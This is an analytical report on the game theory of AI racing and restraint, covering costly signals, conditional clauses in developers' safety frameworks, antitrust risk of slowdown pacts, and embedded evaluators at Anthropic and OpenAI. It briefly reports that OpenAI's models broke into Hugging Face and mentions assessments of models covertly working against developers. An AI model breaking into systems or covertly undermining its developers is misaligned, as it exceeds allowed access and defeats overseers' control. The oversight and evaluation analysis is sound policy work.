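Patell and Guest (2026) model these signals for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have no reason to start a war to stop it from getting such AI. Some of the paper's conclusions depend on how much a state could gain by deceiving its adversaries.

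#### Sunk costs

The running example at p = 0.5 shows when a sunk cost works as a signal. Suppose a developer is either sincere, and will be Careful if its rival is, or a committed racer that will go Fast regardless. The rival will be Careful only if it thinks the developer is sincere. A sincere developer gets 50 if the rival believes it is sincere, and a racer gets 40. If the rival doesn't believe this, either kind of developer ends up in a race and gets 25. The sincere developer would therefore give up as much as 25 to be believed, and the racer only 15, so only the sincere developer would accept a sunk cost of 20.

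Suppose that beating a Careful rival is worth an extra 30 to the racer, as long as no disaster follows. At p = 0.5 this adds 15 to its expected payoff, so the racer would give up as much as 30 to be believed. It would then accept any sunk cost that the sincere developer would accept. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs fail as signals between states for this reason. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it could go on to dominate its adversaries.

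OpenAI incurred a sunk cost in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it planned to release while it tightened the security of its research systems. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements were slowing releases. These delays are costly, but they are weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions towards its rivals, because a company determined to win would also need to stop its models from escaping and attacking other companies.

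#### Instalment costs

CSET's examples of instalment costs include tools that account for the use of chips in data centres and continuing checks on AI systems. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies is similar because a company would have to keep accommodating the evaluators.

Patell and Guest find that instalments, like sunk costs, fail between states because the sender pays whether or not it keeps its word. Payments due in five years are even less of a deterrent to a developer that expects to win the race within a year. Embedded evaluators may still be useful because they could notice a developer speeding up and tell others.

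#### Tying hands and reducible costs

A penalty that applies only when a sender breaks its word is more promising, because a sincere sender never incurs it. In the example, a guaranteed loss of 30 would cancel what the more ambitious racer gains by being believed. The loss could come from a fine, or from customers and staff leaving after the company breaks a public promise.

Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would restrain a state with overwhelming power. Its voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the state. More generally, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to whoever wins, which they call the power shift problem. A company that wins a contest for customers still has to deal with courts, investors and staff, so it is easier to deter than a dominant state. That difference shrinks if the company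 expects AI to make it more powerful than any government.

A reducible cost avoids some of this difficulty because the sender pays in advance. Suppose both developers deposit money with a third party, which returns it only to a developer that stays Careful. A deposit of 30 removes the ambitious racer's gain if the third party always detects a breach. A fine would have to be 60 to do the same, because at p = 0.5 the racer would survive to pay it only half the time. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but note that using them to show restraint has little precedent and that the gains from breaking a promise may be too large for any practical deposit to offset.

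CSET gives the milder example of investing in AI models that are easier to interpret. This is expensive at first but could make later safety work cheaper. A developer that intended to skip that work would never recover the investment.

A sender's intentions can also change after sending a signal, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A sunk cost that one chief executive accepted is poor evidence of what a successor will do, whereas a deposit still gives the successor a reason to keep the promise. Patell and Guest also consider making a breach impossible, for example with chips that block certain uses. They cite an estimate that this technology could take several years to develop. Even with such chips, rivals would need to know that there were no secret data centres.

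### Safety frameworks as best-response rules

Parts of developers' published safety frameworks specify how they may respond to their rivals, much like a strategy in a game.

OpenAI announced such a provision in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says, "we may adjust our requirements." Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and find that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

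GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still plans to maintain some protections on its own, such as those that stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

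An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
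- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of that kind, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could also afford, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the equilibrium in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The second is the "Careful if you are" half of a matching pledge. None of the three requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

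Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, says that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it also considers which models are already available. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if equally capable ones have few protections. A rival's weak protections can therefore make an otherwise unacceptable release acceptable.

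#### Are these clauses realistic or contagious?

The case for such clauses is that a developer is unlikely to keep an unconditional promise. At p = 0.2, a developer facing a Fast rival gets 16 from being Careful and 40 from being Fast, so rivals have little reason to believe a promise to be Careful regardless of what they do. Anthropic argues that if only careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A conditional clause is easier to believe because the developer will probably want to follow it. It also gives rivals a reason to be careful if doing so would lead the developer to be careful too.

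The argument against conditional pledges is that one company's lapse can spread to all the others. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's provision soon after the company announced it. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5 percent chance of lowering its safeguards in a given year. If the others all follow whenever one does, each developer's chance of ending up with weaker safeguards rises from 5 to about 23 percent. But this comparison assumes that companies with unconditional promises would keep them while a rival raced ahead, which supporters of conditional pledges doubt.

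The harm from a second lapse depends on the type of danger. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can use whichever model has the weakest protections, so a second weakly protected model may add little risk. The risk of accidents inside companies can grow with each careless developer. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, five of them together create a 41 percent chance of at least one. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is therefore easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control.

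The clauses also differ in what happens when a developer is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI needs confirmation of a rival's lapse before it can lower its safeguards, so they stay in place by default. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' precautions takes effect only when it has strong evidence of those precautions, so by default the commitment doesn't apply. If every developer waited for such evidence, none would be bound to be careful, even if all were willing to be. Anthropic's promise to publish regular risk reports, some with outside reviews, could help by giving competitors evidence about its precautions.

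### When a pledge looks like a cartel

A pledge to slow down if competitors do the same can also be legally risky. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A company can legally slow down on its own, and it can usually copy a rival's decision without breaking the law. The risk arises when public statements and the replies to them amount to an agreement.

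A company can face legal trouble for inviting a competitor to coordinate, even if the competitor doesn't accept. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, had used a public earnings call to invite its only major competitor to end a price war.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged harm is to the companies' paying customers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites no secret documents. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

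According to Stan, the consumers also use the companies' caution against them in the complaint. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the company would not wait for one. The consumers present Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence of intent. These are allegations, but they show why public pledges are legally awkward. Pledges may work better the more clearly rivals respond to each other's statements, but clearer responses also make the pledges look more like an agreement.

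#### The argument over an exemption

The companies asked for different things. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as a narrow one, limited to safety measures, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, with no broader agreement to slow development. TechCentral.ie reports that Lehane compared them to the airline industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

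Critics worry that an antitrust exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a shared safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models reach the market.

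The running example shows why regulators might be suspicious even of a pact that reduced a real danger. Suppose that going Fast also costs each developer 10 in extra chips and staff. With no hazard, each would get 50 if both were Careful and 40 if both were Fast. They would welcome a pact to slow down whether or not AI was dangerous, so their wish for one is no evidence either way. The pact would also make customers wait longer for better products.

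Some officials think existing antitrust law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk. The statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

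Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. In September 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Sharing this information could change developers' estimates of the hazard, and might turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If Fast is still the dominant strategy, developers would also need enforceable pledges about speed, which the exemption, as reported, doesn't cover.

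A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by legally requiring every developer to move at the same pace, since companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other. Without such a law, developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. They have little general guidance to rely on, because aicentral reported in July that the government had withdrawn its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needed special protection.

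## Repeated play, delayed monitoring and trust

Developers may be able to hold each other to an agreement that no outside party can enforce, because they compete for years and each can respond to a rival's breach by speeding up its own development later.

### Punishing a breach in later rounds

Suppose the two developers in the running example play the same game every month, with a new market worth 100 each time. At p = 0.2, Fast is dominant if they play only once. With repeated play, each can follow a rule called a grim trigger, which is to be Careful as long as both have always been Careful and to go Fast forever after any breach.

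Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. Keeping to the rule yields 50 every month, while a breach yields 64 once and 40 from then on. Keeping to it is a best response if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 64 + 40δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 14/24, or about 0.58.

A developer that commits a breach gains 14 now and loses 10 in every later month. The threat is credible because Fast is the best response to a rival that plays Fast.

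This calculation assumes that a disaster destroys only one month's market. If a disaster ended both companies for good, a breach would also put their later income at risk, and a weight of 0.39 would be enough.

A developer that expects the race to end soon gives the future little weight. If it sees a 50 percent chance that someone will win outright within the month, δ is at most 0.5 and the threat doesn't deter it. The threat also fails if both developers know which month will be the last. Fast is dominant in that month whatever happened before, so neither developer has anything to lose by going Fast in the month before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

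The rival also has to notice the breach. If that takes k months, the developer collects 64 each month until then, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 14/24. Suppose δ is 0.9 because both developers see a 10 percent chance each month that someone will win the race. The threat then deters a breach if the rival would notice within five months. If the monthly chance is 15 percent, the rival has to notice within three.

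Developers can also wrongly conclude that a rival has cheated. If there is a 2 percent chance each month that either developer makes this mistake, a grim trigger has a 64 percent chance of starting a race within 50 months. A milder threat does less damage after a false alarm and can still deter cheating. At δ = 0.9, two months of racing followed by a return to Careful reduces a cheating developer's payoff by 10 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 17.1, which is more than the 14 it gained, provided that the rival notices within a month.

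Racing every month is also an equilibrium, so it could help if a developer publicly told its rivals which rule it is following and what it would treat as a breach.

### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies this kind of enforcement when the danger depends on how far AI capability is ahead of safety. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

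A disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Firms that start level with the threshold can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing at speed g. But a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so racing is better for both if the hazard is below that. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, which divide the game into three regimes.

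| Hazard while a firm is above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the paper's "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold. A grim trigger can also sustain pacing in the middle regime, but not below 0.5, where the firms would rather race anyway.

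Even a hazard of 0.5 is high, since it gives a 39 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs. If g is 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because racing is then only slightly faster than pacing. More patient firms are at least as willing to pace as less patient ones. The model treats safety progress as independent of the firms, so a pause gives safety research time to catch up but doesn't speed it up.

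In the middle regime, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.345 by racing immediately. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader does better by letting it catch up.

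A statement could therefore help the firms settle on pacing. This is an inference, because the firms in the model can't send messages. A laggard's promise to pace after catching up is also open to Aumann's objection, since a laggard that meant to keep racing would gain from the leader slowing down too. Below the lower cutoff, even a promise the leader fully believed would not make permanent pacing an equilibrium.

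### How late a rival can find out

Developers can keep a new model to themselves for months, so rivals can be late to discover a change in speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a second version of its model in which each firm's capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag L. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for a period L before its rival responds. If full speed is 1 and the agreed speed is g, the firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

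Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and let λ be a constant hazard. Pacing forever is worth

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Racing in secret until the rival finds out, and then racing openly, is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫ᴸ^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first integral, from 0 to L, covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The second, from L onwards, covers the open race, and the factor in front of it is the benefit of the lead. The longest lag at which pacing survives solves B(L) = P(0).

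With r = 3 and the earlier values, P(0) is 0.4, and the second equation simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − w)/(1.5 + λ) + w/(2 + λ), where w = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L).

This is a weighted average of what a cheat would get if the rival never found out, 1/(1.5 + λ), and what it would get if the rival responded immediately, 1/(2 + λ). A longer lag puts more weight on the first.

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Race without ever being caught | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
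|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

When racing is less dangerous, cheating has to be detected faster, because the only punishment is a race and a safer race deters firms less. At a hazard of 0.9, a race lowers each firm's value from 0.400 to 0.345, while a firm that cheated and was never caught would raise its value only to 0.417. The rival can therefore take as long as 0.61 time units to respond and still deter cheating. At 0.6, a race lowers the cheating firm's value by just 0.015, while cheating undetected could raise it by 0.076, so the rival has to respond within 0.09 time units. At 1, racing is so dangerous, even when only one firm does it, that a firm would gain nothing by cheating even if it were never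 caught.

The time unit doesn't correspond to a particular number of months. If it were a year, the two lags would be about seven months and one month. The comparison matters more than either figure. Firms that agree the danger is moderate need much better monitoring than firms that agree it is extreme. Better monitoring doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

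### When stopping is final

The firms in that model can pause and restart. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. Here the danger comes from developing new capabilities, so once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

A firm deciding whether to continue weighs the hazard against the proportional gain in profit from a little more capability. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier (the capability of the more advanced firm) always ends up between two limits. At the lower limit, a firm would stop if its rival were still at the starting point. At the upper limit, it would stop if its rival had stopped at the same level.

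In one of the paper's examples, two firms divide a prize according to their capabilities, and both the prize and the hazard grow as the firms advance. With moderate rivalry (γ = 1, β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2), the limits are 1.9 and 3.5. If the firms always split the prize evenly, there is no rivalry and both limits are 1.0. The probability of a disaster by the time the firms stop is 22 percent without rivalry and between 44 and 78 percent with it.

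At the upper limit, each firm would stop if the other did, so either can end the race there by stopping first, without a promise from its rival. The race therefore can't go past that limit. Below it, each firm would gain by continuing alone, so the firms either stop at different times or both stop at the limit. An agreement to stop together earlier would fail for the same reason, even if each firm could see exactly what the other was doing.

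Delayed news weakens this result. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the rival's continued development could still cause a disaster that destroys them both. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes a disaster certain. If the delay is short enough, and the paper's conditions on later profits and hazards hold, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each firm still prefers the other to stop first, so they may go past the upper limit, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

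These results depend on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the risk persisted after that, the firms would respond to how fast it was growing rather than to its size. A severe but steady risk would then never make them stop, because they would face it whether or not they stopped.

### Trust and the temptation to wait

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by assuming that each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that races forever. In their model, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

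In the paper's main example, a firm's value relative to its current profits is 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. When news of a stop takes two time units on average, there are three zones of trust:

- Below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even between two rational firms.
- From 8.7 to 17.4 percent, rational firms may all stop immediately or may all race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
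- Above 17.4 percent, a firm would stop first if it expected its rival to wait for the news and then follow. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability has an upper bound that falls as trust rises. It is 4.4 percent when trust is 50 percent.

These thresholds are low because the race in the example is so dangerous that a firm loses little if it stops and its rival does not. A public statement could matter if it moved a rival's trust across a threshold, but a firm that never intended to stop could make the same statement.

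Faster news can make stopping harder. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the expected value of four strategies when trust is 8.3 percent. "Stop now" and "wait for news" assume that a rational rival stops immediately, while "stop first" assumes that a rational rival waits for news.

| Average delay of news | Stop now | Wait for news of the rival's stop | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
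|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | A firm gains by stopping first |

When a firm is slow to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for confirmation carries a large risk of disaster, so the firm does better to stop on trust. Faster news makes waiting safer, so each firm would rather check that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. At this level of trust, stopping together is no longer an equilibrium when the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units.

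If news becomes faster still, the first firm to stop can expect a rational rival to follow quickly. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the average delay is below about 0.56. Early stopping is then possible again, with one firm stopping first and the other following, but at a delay of 0.5 the paper's bound still allows up to a 90 percent chance that two rational firms race forever.

The temptation to wait is strong partly because a stop is final. A developer that pauses for a few months can resume if it learns that its rival didn't pause, so it risks less by going first. Fudenberg and Koh expect that when stops are reversible, the threat to resume could support earlier stopping but could also prolong the race beyond the upper limit.

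### What embedded evaluators see

An outside observer could shorten the monitoring lag without making a developer publish its research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the example of an evaluator embedded at a developer to track its internal progress, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Two developers made arrangements with embedded evaluators in late 2026.

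#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's team can see much of this information and publish its conclusions.

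According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

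Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

In an earlier, separate project, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 5, 2026). The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

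Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could give others a roadmap and increase the risks that worry METR.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject and terms.

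| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff tell it |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehavior after training | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
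| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

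OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, OpenAI can request redactions to the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions and report that OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said.

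Critics say that these terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

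Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. It also describes a problem that more access wouldn't solve. Three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or reached wrong conclusions with too much confidence.

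### Whether rivals learn enough to respond

To enforce an agreement about speed, a developer needs to know how fast its rival is progressing, but not what methods the rival uses. METR's report on Anthropic reveals a lot about speed despite the redactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The article also lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

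Public releases would have been a poor substitute. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could believe that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Rivals did not learn this until almost four months later. In the monthly version of the running example, that is soon enough if the chance of someone winning the race is 10 percent a month, but too late if it is 15 percent.

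A permanent team could find a change sooner, but rivals would still have to wait for the team to publish. If it reported every three months and each report took six weeks to clear redactions, a developer that sped up just after one report's cutoff could keep its rivals from finding out for four and a half months. A duty to report large changes of speed immediately would shorten this delay much more than additional access would.

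The measurements are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. That is precise enough to show rivals that Anthropic had sped up considerably, but a pact that allowed a 10 percent increase and prohibited a 30 percent one would need a much more precise measure to avoid false alarms.

OpenAI's assessments reveal less about speed because they have a different purpose. A rival that read all of them could learn whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its tests would catch the misbehavior, but not necessarily whether the company had started to build faster. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI later released data on how well its models predict text over time, which thezvi calls an excellent sign. But a single release of data can't alert rivals to a later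 change, as a team with continuing access could.

Redactions do less harm to enforcement if rivals trust the evaluator. METR can report that a developer has doubled its speed and leave out how, but when the supporting evidence is missing, rivals have to rely on METR's judgement. According to NDTV, experts worry that the companies choose their own evaluators. Rivals would have more reason to trust a report if they had helped choose the evaluator.

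Matching pledges also require each company to be able to see what the other is doing. If outsiders can monitor only Anthropic, OpenAI can respond to Anthropic's conduct, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI. METR works with both companies, but Anthropic's confidentiality rules prevent the METR team embedded there from exchanging findings with colleagues elsewhere, so rivals have to depend on what METR publishes.

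One organization can inspect several AI developers at the same time. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same period. That inspection assessed the risk from misbehaving AI agents, but a similar one could compare how fast the companies are moving and publish all their results on the same day. Inspections would also need to be frequent, because the results can take weeks to come out. METR finished its inspection in mid-March and published the report in May.

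## What developers said and did, 2023 to 2026

Developers made joint promises about safety years before any of them let in embedded evaluators. Their promises and later conduct provide only a rough test of the game theory models, because politics, technology and the companies' finances all changed at the same time, and the companies keep most of their plans secret.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

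In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that these were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Four of the original seven also founded the Frontier Model Forum. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, by the law firm Akin, lists the forum's aims as safety research, best practices and sharing information.

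In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

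A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well but withhold the details because publishing them could help thieves. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it covers only companies that made them, and some may have promised what they were already doing.

In May 2024, 16 companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. By December 2025, METR listed 12 companies with a published policy of this kind, including 10 of the original 16.

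The Seoul promise not to develop a model if its risks are too great directly affects development speed, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. At p = 0.2 in the running example, a rival would have little reason to believe it. Each signatory also decides for itself which risks are too great, so outsiders would struggle to show that one had broken the promise. By early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all written frameworks in which some precautions depend on what competitors do. The game-theory models would predict this retreat from unconditional promises, but weaker political pressure for regulation in the United States after 2024 could also explain it.

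### Nine months of warnings

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, both said they would prefer to slow down if others did. Amodei thought the two could work something out if theirs were the only companies involved, and saw competition with China as the obstacle. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, but neither offered to slow down first. A week later, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

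OpenAI and Anthropic both gave further warnings in June, while each was preparing to go public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and argued that governments should have the authority to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the statement, each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

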